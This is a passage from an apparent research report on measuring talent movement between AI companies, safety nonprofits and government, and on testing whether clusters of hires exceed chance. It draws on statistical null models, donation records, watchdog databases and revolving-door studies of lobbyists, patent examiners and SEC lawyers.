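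The leading group still changed from year to year. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which scores a company highly when it hires from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent for non-AI workers.

A company's position in the network was also related to its value. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of PageRank was associated with a rise of about 2.3 percent in the company's value the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce, its assets and other characteristics. In a separate comparison, companies that rose sharply in the ranking gained about 10 percent in value relative to similar companies that did not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good business prospects may attract both workers and investors, so the hiring may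 not have caused the gain. Companies with higher betweenness had lower values, so calling an organisation "central" is ambiguous without naming the measure.

This network can't settle disputes about AI safety organisations because it covers only publicly listed companies, and only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia. It therefore excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period, as well as METR, the universities and the government institutes. The study is useful here mainly as a model of how to publish a method, since it gives every search term and every rule for including a move.

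### Why counts of the same moves disagree

Most public lists of moves between AI companies come from news reports. Keenable SELECT searches the web and automatically writes reports to answer users' questions. In late summer 2026, users asked it several times which researchers had moved between leading AI companies since January 2025. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) listed 68 moves up to August 20. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) listed 21 up to August 24. A cumulative total can't fall, so the difference must come from the reports' methods.

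Changes in the question's wording explain only part of the difference in counts. For an identically worded question, Keenable's *Meta pulled 13 researchers straight out of OpenAI* (2026) found 29 moves up to September 7, and Keenable's *Meta's mid-2025 raid on OpenAI is the biggest corridor* (2026) found 52 up to September 8. The longer list probably counted some moves more than once, since nine combinations of researcher and route each appeared in two or three nearby months. Merging these repeats would leave between 34 and 43 moves, still more than 29.

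The searches also covered different companies. Keenable's *Meta swept up a wave of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025* (2026) covered five and found 33 moves, while Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) covered 13. The wider search counted a researcher's move from Apple to Meta, which the September 7 search left out because it excluded Apple. The wider search also had an instruction to be "extremely thorough". Covering more companies did not always lead to a higher count, since Keenable's *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* (2026) covered eight and found only 21 moves.

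Large companies contain several AI units, so anyone counting job moves has to decide whether to include transfers between them. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) treated Google, DeepMind and Google Research as one employer and did the same for Meta's AI units. It found 41 moves up to August 28. A second Keenable report with the same title found 50 up to August 27 and included Microsoft's work on frontier models, which the first had excluded. It also corrected an error that would have raised the total to 51. The search had initially counted Shengjia Zhao twice, once when he joined Meta from OpenAI in June 2025 and again when he became chief scientist of its superintelligence group in July.

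Dates cause similar problems. The 41-move list has the three members of OpenAI's Zurich office joining Meta in June 2025, and the 21-move list of August 24 has them joining in July. A program that identifies duplicates by name, route and month would count all three moves twice. News reports sometimes give the wrong month too. On August 3, 2026, Axios wrote that Google had lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper "last month", but Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) had reported both departures on June 23.

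A larger problem is that journalists mostly report on famous researchers, such as Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Even the longest of these lists has only 68 moves between all the companies in almost 20 months, while OpenAI alone planned to add thousands of people in 2026. The people on the lists may also move for different reasons and to different places than their less famous colleagues.

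Exits are easier to miss than arrivals, because companies have more reason to announce new recruits than departures. The 68-move list shows Meta gaining 29 people and losing 18, while the 52-record list shows it gaining 28 and losing three. The hiring counts are nearly the same, but Meta looks much better at keeping people in the second list.

A wiki's tally of 105 transitions shows 17 people joining Anthropic and nobody leaving. Yet Keenable's list of August 24 includes one person who left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab in January 2025 and another who left for OpenAI in February 2026. At Zeki Data's 2025 ratio of 22 arrivals for every departure, a fair sample with 17 arrivals would contain fewer than one departure on average. With a sample this small, the zero could mean that almost nobody leaves Anthropic or that the tally omits exits.

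In most of the searches, OpenAI to Meta was the busiest route or tied for first. That ranking is probably more reliable than any of the totals, although the searches are not independent, because they drew on much the same news coverage. None of them helps trace moves to or from AI safety organisations, because they list only moves between AI companies. They would leave out a researcher who left METR for Anthropic, or Anthropic for a university.

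### Linking donations to employers

Federal campaign records list a donor's name, employer and occupation, along with the date, amount and recipient of each donation. A journalist can find everyone who named a certain employer and see which candidates and committees they supported. Pho and Waldron (2026) did this for AI companies, using filings from January 2025 to June 2026, in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

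Much of the money concerned Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who supported state laws on AI safety. Forty-five Anthropic employees gave him about $254,000 directly, and 16 OpenAI employees gave him $86,000. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two networks of political committees, one of which spent heavily against Bores. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the employees who donated supported the same committee, which favours AI safety regulation.

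The records establish these donations, but the "OpenAI workers" in the headline are a very small share of the company's staff. Pho and Waldron did not give staff totals, but the 16 OpenAI donors are about 0.4 percent of its staff in March 2026, and Anthropic's 45 donors are less than 1 percent of its staff in September. Donors at each company gave Bores about $5,500 on average, close to the legal limit of $7,000 per candidate, so Anthropic's total was larger mostly because more of its staff donated. Zhao Li, a New York University researcher whom Pho and Waldron interviewed, described the donors as a subset of workers with strong political opinions.

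One donor can also account for most of a total. DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of it came from one person.

The employer field contains mistakes. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which analysed similar records up to March 2026, found $17,500 in donations from someone who was listed as an OpenAI employee but had left for Anthropic in 2024. The records also omit people who have given less than $200 in total. Anyone using donations to trace job moves would have to check each change of employer against another source.

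Donation dates can help distinguish selection from influence, because they show whether someone supported the same causes before joining a company. Similar donations from staff at several organisations are weak evidence of a common plan, since people with the same concerns often choose the same candidates.

### Watchdog databases

Several groups maintain databases of connections between companies and government. LittleSis, a project of the nonprofit Public Accountability Initiative, covers people with unusual wealth or influence. Its staff and volunteers enter board seats, jobs, donations and school ties from news articles and public filings, and software updates some of the data. By May 2026, LittleSis listed about 1.86 million relationships between some 303,000 people and 136,000 organisations.

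Each entry therefore has more than eight relationships on average, so it is easy to find a chain of three or four links between two prominent people. A chain might connect a safety researcher to an AI company because the researcher and one of the company's executives attended the same university decades apart. LittleSis' *Disclaimer* requires contributors to document what they add but warns that nobody formally reviews all of it. The database is useful for finding sources but is a poor guide to how much a connection matters.

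OpenSecrets maintains a database of people who served in Congress or the executive branch and then became lobbyists or joined organisations involved in policy. The National Press Foundation's *When One Administration Ends, Where Do All Those Top Officials Go?* says the database's biographies combine government, news, nonprofit and corporate sources. Users can look up where a particular official went, but they can't calculate what share of officials became lobbyists, because the database omits former officials who became teachers or retired.

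The Google Transparency Project searched for job moves involving a single company. Campaign for Accountability (2016), the watchdog that ran the project, released a dataset of White House meetings taken from visitor logs and another of job moves. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's US Revolving Door* reported 258 moves by 251 people between Google or related firms and the federal government or national political campaigns under President Obama. Researchers searched for profiles that mentioned both Google and a government job, then checked dates where they could.

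The project's broad inclusion rules covered law firms that had worked for Google, people who had held another job in between, and appointments to advisory boards, which a Google executive could accept without leaving Google. Its list of Federal Trade Commission recruits includes a commissioner who joined a law firm that had represented the company. These connections may deserve attention, but many are not moves from one employer to another. The project also did not run the same search for other companies, so its total cannot show whether Google was unusual.

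The dataset and its rules were published, which let other people examine and extend them. Exposing the Invisible describes investigators who combined the dataset with information from LinkedIn, Twitter and news sites.

A more recent tracker, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), identified 98 senior officials who had gone on to AI companies or related firms, including consultancies and investors. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. For Palantir, it gave three in a heading but two in the text.

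The Revolving Door Project argues that these officials bring knowledge and contacts that could help the companies weaken regulation, and that a future Democratic administration should not give such people senior posts. It acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some of them out, but says they could have found work elsewhere. The tracker shows that AI companies have hired many people who know how government works. But a president makes roughly 4,000 political appointments, and nearly all of Biden's appointees needed new jobs by January 2025. Readers can't tell whether 98 is a large number without knowing how many went to banks, law firms or universities.

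### Publishing a fair count

To measure fairly how often people move from a safety nonprofit to an AI company, researchers and journalists also have to count the people who stayed and those who left for other employers. They then need a statistical test to tell whether the rate is higher than chance would produce.

Researchers should set the inclusion rules before counting and publish them with the list. The rules should cover interns, contractors, board members, people who held another job in between, and organisations that split or changed their names. Where a rule is debatable, researchers can count both ways and report a range, such as "between four and seven people", so that readers can see how much the total depends on the choice of rule.

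A reply from the people or organisations involved can correct a wrong date or reveal that someone stayed out of decisions about a future employer. Pho and Waldron asked OpenAI about the donations, and the company referred them to its statement that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves. Transformer printed Anthropic's reply and corrected its article twice. It also disclosed that its main funder was Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees appeared among the donors. The Revolving Door Project invites corrections to its published tracker, but a mistake may spread before anyone reports it.

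Most people who change jobs in AI are not public figures, and junior researchers do not need to be named in a count of moves. Naming someone is easier to justify when they held a position of public trust, such as evaluating a company's models, and the dates of their move are relevant to whether their evaluation was impartial.

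## Whether a cluster of hires is larger than chance would produce

To test a count of moves against chance, an analyst needs a null model, a calculation of how many moves ordinary hiring would produce. The simplest one multiplies four quantities:

expected moves = staff × leaving rate × destination share × years.

If a safety nonprofit has 40 staff, 15 percent of them leave each year, and 30 percent of those who leave join a certain AI company, the expected number of moves to that company is 40 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 1.8 a year. These inputs are hypothetical, but a leaving rate of 15 percent is in the middle of the range that retention at the AI companies suggests.

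### How often chance produces four moves

The actual number of moves will vary around 1.8 from year to year. If people decide independently of each other, a Poisson model gives the probability of each possible number:

probability of *k* moves = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

where λ is the expected number. With λ = 1.8, the chance of no moves is 17 percent, and the chances of one, two and three moves are 30, 27 and 16 percent. That leaves 11 percent for four or more. Four people leaving this nonprofit for the same company in one year would therefore be slightly more surprising than three heads in a row from a fair coin.

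The answer is sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured for safety nonprofits. The chance of four or more moves falls to about 5 percent if the leaving rate is 11 percent instead of 15, and rises to 22 percent if the leaving rate is 20 percent.

The 11 percent applies to a nonprofit that somebody chose before looking at its departures, but critics usually notice an organisation because of a cluster of departures. If there are 20 nonprofits like this one, the chance that none of them loses four or more people to the company is 0.89 to the power of 20, or about 10 percent. There is therefore about a 90 percent chance that at least one will, so a critic who finds such a cluster has found something that was likely to occur by chance alone.

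| Moves to the company in one year | Chance at one nonprofit chosen in advance | Chance at one or more of 20 nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 11% | 90% |
| 5 or more | 3.6% | 52% |
| 6 or more | 1.0% | 19% |
| 7 or more | 0.3% | 5% |

If a critic can also choose the year, 20 nonprofits over five years give 100 chances to find a cluster, and at least one cluster of four is practically certain. The critic can avoid this problem by using the first cluster only to pick the nonprofit, then counting its departures in the following year. If four more people leave for the same company, the 11 percent figure applies to that second group.

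A strict test will also miss most real steering in organisations this small. Suppose somebody secretly doubled the share of leavers who joined the company, from 30 to 60 percent. The expected number of moves would rise to 3.6, but the nonprofit would reach seven moves only about 7 percent of the time. A count consistent with chance therefore doesn't rule out steering.

### SignalFire's transfer ratios

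The same arithmetic applies to SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire expected some of this because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff, but it called the scale of the shift striking.

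Suppose 300 engineers leave a large company in a year and 10 percent of them join a smaller rival, while 30 engineers leave the rival and 20 percent of them join the large company. Then 30 engineers move to the rival and 6 move to the large company, a ratio of 5 to 1. The ratio favours the rival only because the large company had ten times as many leavers. The rival's leavers were twice as likely to join the large company as the large company's leavers were to join the rival.

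"More likely" can also refer to either the number of engineers who move or the share who do. If 30 of the large company's 2,000 engineers moved to the rival and 6 of the rival's 500 moved to the large company, the ratio is 5 to 1 by number but 1.25 to 1 by share (1.5 percent against 1.2 percent). SignalFire did not explain which of these its ratios compare.

It also did not publish the number of engineers at each company, the number who left, or the share of leavers who went to each destination. Without these counts, readers can't tell how stable the ratios are. One extra move in the other direction would halve a ratio of 8 to 1 if it came from eight people against one, but would barely change it if it came from 80 against ten. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) did not update the ratios.

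A rough calculation suggests that eight people could move from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, even if leavers had no unusual preference for Anthropic. Zeki Data's figures for 2025 imply that OpenAI's technical staff left at about 3.5 times the rate of Anthropic's. If leavers from each company were equally likely to choose the other, OpenAI would have needed only about 2.3 times as many engineers as Anthropic to produce the 8 to 1 ratio. The calculation is only illustrative, because Zeki Data's figures are for 2025 and SignalFire's data are from 2023 and 2024.

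Anthropic's low leaving rate may mean that engineers liked working there, so the ratio probably reflects the company's popularity to some extent. But popularity is not evidence that anyone was placing people at Anthropic or drawing them out of OpenAI for a purpose other than hiring good engineers.

### Choosing the reference class

The leaving rate and destination share have to come from a comparison group, or reference class. For a safety researcher, that group could be all software engineers, machine learning researchers or other safety specialists, and the choice can determine whether a cluster of hires appears larger than chance would produce.

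SignalFire reported an annual leaving rate of about 9 percent in 2026 for engineers at 12 large technology companies. Any one AI company can hire only a tiny share of all engineers who change jobs, perhaps 1 percent. For machine learning researchers, the best available figure for this share comes from DeepMind, where 25 percent of departing researchers and engineers went to Anthropic. No comparable figure exists for safety specialists. Zeki's results, as Nolan reported them, separate out some specialisms, such as language models and related systems (19.2 percent of DeepMind's leavers), but not safety. The table assumes that half of departing safety specialists would choose the company, and applies each set of rates to the nonprofit with 40 staff.

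| Reference class | Leaving rate | Share joining the company | Expected moves in a year | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at large technology companies | 9% (SignalFire) | 1% (hypothetical) | 0.04 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Machine learning researchers | 15% (hypothetical) | 25% (Zeki, for DeepMind) | 1.5 | 7% |
| AI safety specialists | 15% (hypothetical) | 50% (hypothetical) | 3.0 | 35% |

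The same four departures look impossible by chance in the first row but ordinary in the last, so a critic can get the answer they want by comparing safety researchers with all engineers, and a defender by comparing them with a handful of very similar people.

There is good evidence against using a very broad group. *Inter-industry labor flows* (Neffke, Otto and Weyh, 2017) used German social security records, covering about 20 million workers a year, to compare job changes between narrowly defined industries with a simulation in which people chose industries at random, in proportion to the number of jobs in each. Workers stayed in their own industry 39 times more often than in the simulation. On average, industries with 5 percent of all jobs took in 62 percent of the people leaving a given industry (70 percent among better-paid workers), compared with 14 percent in the simulation.

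Nearly every group of specialists would therefore look suspicious when compared with the whole workforce. Neffke and colleagues attributed most of the pattern to skills, because people avoid jobs that would waste what they know. They acknowledged that people may also choose employers that share their values, or hear about jobs through friends. Both could matter more for safety researchers, many of whom chose their field because they worried about AI.

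A reference class can also be too narrow. If a nonprofit's funder is accused of steering people and the comparison group is other nonprofits with the same funder, the base rate may already include the steering, which would make the accusation almost impossible to confirm. The most useful single comparison is probably with machine learning researchers of similar seniority, in the same region and years, who do not work on safety. An analyst should choose the comparison group before counting and also show the results for a broader and a narrower group.

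### Reshuffling the moves

Another approach takes its base rate from the network of moves itself. The analyst keeps each leaver's old employer fixed, shuffles the new employers among the leavers, and counts how many people now go from the nonprofit to the company. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a count as high as the real one.

The baseline keeps each employer's actual number of leavers and arrivals, so a company that hires heavily doesn't look suspicious merely because it is large. *The role of relatedness and strategic linkages between domestic and MNE sectors* calls this baseline the configuration null model.

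 That 2021 paper and Neffke and colleagues both calculate the average result with a simple formula:

expected moves from A to B = (all moves out of A × all moves into B) ÷ all moves.

The earlier example, with a university, a nonprofit, a government institute and two AI companies, had 16 moves in total. Three people left the nonprofit and six joined Company A, so the formula gives 3 × 6 ÷ 16, or about 1.1 moves from the nonprofit to Company A. The actual number was two, which looks like more than chance would produce.

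In such a small network, however, the formula is misleading because it allows people to "move" to the employer they already have. Company A's five leavers can't fill any of its six vacancies, so all six must go to people from elsewhere. If the analyst excludes every shuffle that returns someone to their old employer, the expected number of moves from the nonprofit to Company A rises to about 1.8. Two or more such moves occur in about 65 percent of the remaining shuffles, so the apparent excess disappears.

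Reshuffling treats everyone as interchangeable, so it could assign a safety researcher to a sales job. Analysts can reduce this problem by shuffling only among people in the same specialism and year. Li and colleagues used a related method to study listed companies. They calculated the expected moves by keeping the number of AI workers leaving each sector fixed and assuming that these workers chose destinations in the same proportions as non-AI workers. In the United States, more AI workers than expected moved from each sector into technology companies. Analysts could use the same method to compare safety researchers with other machine learning researchers, if someone collected the data.

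Large groups of workers often appear to change jobs when their employer has only merged, split or received a new identification number. For this reason, Neffke and colleagues removed about 531,000 apparent job changes a year, more than a quarter of the total. Excluding group moves in the same way would correctly leave out the staff who became METR when it separated from the Alignment Research Center. But it could also remove a real case of a team leaving together, which a critic may want to study.

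### Ordinary causes of clusters

A cluster may arise simply because a specialism has very few employers. According to Nolan, DeepMind made 49 percent of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 percent in 2025–26. If leavers from a 40-person London nonprofit had joined DeepMind in those proportions, the chance of four or more doing so in a year would have been about 34 percent in the earlier period and 3 percent in the later one. Using a destination share that is a few years old can therefore overstate or understate how unusual a cluster is.

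Employers also hire people their staff already know. *Social Connections and the Sorting of Workers to Firms* (Eliason, Hensvik and colleagues, 2019) used official Swedish registers to identify people's relatives, former co-workers, classmates and neighbours. It found that employers were much more likely to hire a worker who had lost a job if that worker had such a connection to someone on their staff, and concluded that the connections caused the difference.

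The effect can be large even when people move within a single organisation. *Organizations, teams, and job mobility* (2025) used nine years of monthly personnel records from a large American organisation whose staff applied for internal vacancies. More than 30 percent of job changes reunited people who had previously worked in the same team, far more than the supply of workers, the demand for them and their occupations would explain. The figure doesn't necessarily apply to moves between AI employers, but it shows how much a model can miss if it assumes people choose jobs independently.

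Business relationships have a similar effect. *Worker Mobility and Domestic Production Networks* (Cardoza, Grigoli and colleagues, 2020) combined records of transactions between firms in the Dominican Republic with employment records, and found that trading relationships influenced which firms workers moved to. An evaluator that tests a company's models also works closely with that company's staff, so some extra hiring between them would be unsurprising.

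Sometimes a whole team follows its leader to a new employer. In *Managerial Poaching and Talent Reallocation*, Jungbauer, Scur and colleagues examined all formal employment contracts in Brazil and found that substantially more workers followed when a firm poached a manager than when it poached a non-manager. They attribute this to managers' knowledge of which former staff are good, which the new employer can use to recruit them.

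Employers may also value people who already work well together. *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms*, which covered all non-government workers in Denmark, found that people who changed employers together earned 5.5 percent more than people who moved independently. The difference appeared across a wide range of occupations, and referrals and aggressive hiring did not explain it. The paper attributes the premium to skills that the co-workers have as a group and can take to a new employer.

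AI companies provide several examples. After John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. In August, Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start a company, Discovery Loop. Nolan also described how OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, recruited 20 people from OpenAI for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it in February 2025. Less than a year later, Fortune (2026) described reports that at least two more researchers, one of them bound for OpenAI, were leaving the start-up within days of earlier departures.

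Group moves also make large clusters more likely without changing the average. Suppose the nonprofit with 40 staff still loses an average of 1.8 people a year to the company, but they always leave in pairs. The chance of losing four or more in a year rises from 11 to 23 percent. If they always leave in groups of four, it rises to 36 percent. The simple Poisson model therefore underestimates the chance of a large cluster when friends or teams move together.

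### The dartboard test

Economists faced the same problem when they studied why industries cluster in particular places. *Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Ellison and Glaeser, 1997) compares the real locations of American factories with those expected if each factory had chosen its state at random, with a higher chance of choosing states that had more manufacturing.

The comparison allows for the fact that some industries have only a few large factories. About 75 percent of workers in the vacuum cleaner industry were in its four largest plants, so those workers had to be in four states at most, even if the plants had chosen their locations at random. Ellison and Glaeser measured an industry's concentration, *G*, by taking the difference between each state's share of the industry and its share of all manufacturing, squaring the differences and adding them up. Their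 model predicts an average of

*G* = (1 − Σ*x*²) × (γ + (1 − γ)*H*),

where *x* is each state's share of all manufacturing employment and *H* is higher when a few large plants dominate the industry. The remaining term, γ, measures clustering beyond chance. It is zero if the plants behave like independent darts, and one if they all end up in the same state.

"Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries: A Dartboard Approach" (Ellison and Glaeser, 1997) reports more clustering than chance would produce in 446 of 459 industries, although in many of them the excess was slight. To apply the method to hiring, an analyst would treat people leaving their jobs as the factories and AI companies as the states. A team that moves together would count as one large factory.

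Two different forces can raise γ. One is natural advantage, such as the Californian climate that attracts winemakers. The other is spillovers, the benefits that factories get from being near each other, which Ellison and Glaeser compared to welding some of the darts together before throwing them. If *a* is the strength of natural advantage and *s* the strength of spillovers, then

γ = *a* + *s* − *as*.

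A value of 0.2 could come entirely from natural advantage, entirely from spillovers, or from about 0.11 of each. All three produce the same expected concentration, so the measurement cannot distinguish them. Ellison and Glaeser also doubted that more detailed statistics about the same locations would help, because the answer would depend on further assumptions.

In hiring, a natural advantage is anything that attracts many people to a company separately, such as its pay or its reputation for safety. Spillovers occur when friends or teams want to work together. A secret agreement to place people at the company would also link their moves. If moves from a nonprofit to an AI company clearly exceed what a well-chosen null model predicts, something other than chance caused the excess, but we can't tell which of these causes it was from the number of moves.

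## How hiring can produce influence, and what has been measured

Nobody can observe the same organisation both with and without a particular hire, so researchers have to estimate the hire's influence from a comparison.

Suppose an evaluator criticised an AI company in six of its ten reports in the year before one of its researchers left to work there, and in four of ten the year after. The company's models may have become safer in the meantime, so the drop of two reports doesn't measure influence. If a similar evaluator that lost nobody to the company went from six critical reports to five, the estimated effect of the move is

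(4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1,

or one critical report fewer.

This comparison works only if both evaluators would have changed by the same amount without the move, and selection often violates that assumption. A researcher who has come to trust a company is more likely both to write about it less critically and to join it. In that case, the less critical reports would have appeared even if the company had never hired anyone.

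### Six channels of influence

A move can affect decisions in at least six ways, and each should leave a different sign.

| Channel | How it works | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Former colleagues give the new hire a hearing | The hire becomes less valuable when those contacts lose power |
| Expertise | The hire knows how the rules, tests or models work | The hire stays valuable after the contacts have gone |
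| Leniency towards a hoped-for employer | An official or evaluator avoids annoying a company they may want to join | Softer decisions about that company than about others, before the move |
| Absorption of colleagues' outlook | People come to see problems as those around them do | Views that change after arrival, often in favour of a whole industry |
| Control of an agenda | The hire helps decide which questions get staff and money | Topics that appear or disappear after the hire arrives |
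| Loss of an outside critic | Someone who used to criticise an organisation in public now works for it | Less public criticism, with nobody taking the critic's place |

Someone who hopes to work for a company may be lenient towards it before being hired, so anyone who looks only at what changed after the move will miss this. Hiring can also produce influence in several ways at once. For example, a company that hires a well-known critic for her expertise will probably face less public criticism, whether or not it wanted that, and may hear more criticism in private from its own safety staff.

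### Contacts and expertise

The best evidence on contacts comes from lobbying in Washington, where many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. These lobbyists bring in more revenue than others, which could be because of their contacts or because they are more able. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2011), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two explanations by looking at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left office, since an important contact then loses power but the lobbyist's ability and knowledge stay the same.

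"Revolving Door Lobbyists" tracked lobbyists' revenue in six-month periods from 1998 to 2008, comparing each lobbyist's revenue with its earlier level and with that of other former staff from the same party and chamber. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year at the median. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand, and three years later it was still about 20 percent lower. Lobbyists whose senators had served on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent. Those whose senators served on neither Finance nor Appropriations, the two committees with the most power over money, had no statistically detectable loss. Differences in lobbyists' ability can't easily explain a sudden drop that depends on the senator's committee.

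Only 88 lobbyists in the data lost a connection to a serving senator, so the estimate rests on a fairly small group. Revenue also measures what clients will pay for, which may differ from what they get, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that clients received favourable laws in return.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compares the roles of contacts and expertise in lobbying, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists. It counts lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, concerned the same issue. When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new committee's issues. A lobbyist selling only knowledge of health care would have no reason to follow a politician from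 health to defence. The connection existed before the politician changed committee, so a shared interest in the new subject is unlikely to explain the connection.

Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more for lobbying when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more when it included a relevant specialist. These price differences are weaker evidence than the committee changes, because well-connected lobbyists may have other qualities that clients value.

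But expertise did matter. About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians have little reason to do favours for lobbyists from the other side, so Bertrand and colleagues inferred that the politicians wanted the specialists' information.

The same reasoning applies to the former Biden officials at AI companies. Most of their close contacts in the executive branch lost power in January 2025. A company that hired one of them after that was probably paying for something else, such as knowledge of how government works, contacts in Congress, or contacts who might return to power under a later president. A fall in these officials' pay or responsibilities after an election would be better evidence of the value of contacts than the number of officials hired.

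### Leniency or toughness before a move

Officials who hope to work in the industry they oversee can make themselves attractive in two ways. They can go easy on possible employers, or they can enforce the rules strictly to show how much they know. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the first idea the "rent seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis. They predict different things:

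| Evidence | If officials seek favour through leniency | If officials advertise their skill through toughness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about the future employer | Softer than the same official's other decisions | No softer than the official's other decisions |
| Overall record of officials who leave for industry | Weaker than that of colleagues who stay | Stronger than that of colleagues who stay |
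| Departures to industry when enforcement is strict | Fewer | More |
| Years when industry is hiring heavily | More leniency | More toughness |

The strongest evidence for leniency toward future employers comes from patents. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, usually with little supervision. Many later join law firms that file applications for inventors, where the pay is much higher. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

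To illustrate the comparison, suppose an examiner grants 75 percent of the applications from her future employer and 65 percent of those from another firm, while a colleague who never leaves grants 68 and 66 percent. Her future employer seems to submit slightly better applications, which accounts for two points of her ten-point gap. The other eight points are specific to her and that firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann made this kind of adjustment for every examiner and firm at once and found an average gap of about 8.5 percentage points.

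This removes the effect of generally lenient examiners and generally strong firms, but the examiner might still have received unusually good applications from her future employer. That is unlikely, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit. Another possibility is that she admired the firm from the start and would have judged its work generously even if she had never wanted a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in three ways:

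- **Hiring conditions.** The gap averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth. Admiration for a firm should not depend on whether firms are hiring.
- **Other possible employers.** Examiners also granted about five percentage points more patents to other firms in the same postal district as the firm that hired them. They may have hoped for a job at any of several firms in a place where they wanted to live.
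- **Where examiners studied.** People often want to work near their old college. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near theirs, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. They had chosen their colleges before they judged any applications, so the decisions could not have created the preference for those places.

The additional patents were probably weaker. Citations from later patents are a common though imperfect measure of quality, and patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer of them. But the patents these examiners granted overall received roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents. These examiners may have been better than average at the job but biased in the small part of it that involved future employers.

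The results for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, look quite different. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent had left for private law firms by the time the data ended. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

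SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher in enforcement. When a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 percent more likely.

More able lawyers might win bigger cases and also get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for the lawyers' law schools and experience, and estimated how likely each lawyer was to leave. They also argued that if ability fully explained the pattern, all the best lawyers who left should have had tougher records, but only those who joined specialist firms did. These checks help, but they rule out selection less firmly than near-random assignment does. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based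 in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The patent and SEC results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared an examiner's treatment of a future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers' overall records, and a lawyer could be tough in nearly every case but lenient with one firm.

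Staff at American bank regulators also seem to move to the private sector more often when enforcement is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found this pattern in about 34,000 online career histories. It held even when they compared different states in the same year, which removes the effect of national booms and recessions. If officials were exchanging leniency for jobs, fewer of them should move in periods of strict enforcement.

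This is the weakest of the five studies at ruling out selection, because it doesn't connect any official's decisions to that official's next job. Strict enforcement may also lead banks to hire more people who understand the rules, including officials who had been lenient. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". They also point out that toughness may not serve the public, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to prefer complicated ones.

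More recent work does not settle which hypothesis is right. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) summarises evidence on US federal employees in agencies that have broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries. About 49 percent of these regulators responded to the prospect of a private-sector job, giving up 7.4 percent of the pay they could have earned to keep that prospect open. Regulators who moved to industry had started fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost companies less. This supports the leniency hypothesis, although people who already prefer light regulation may be more willing to work for industry.

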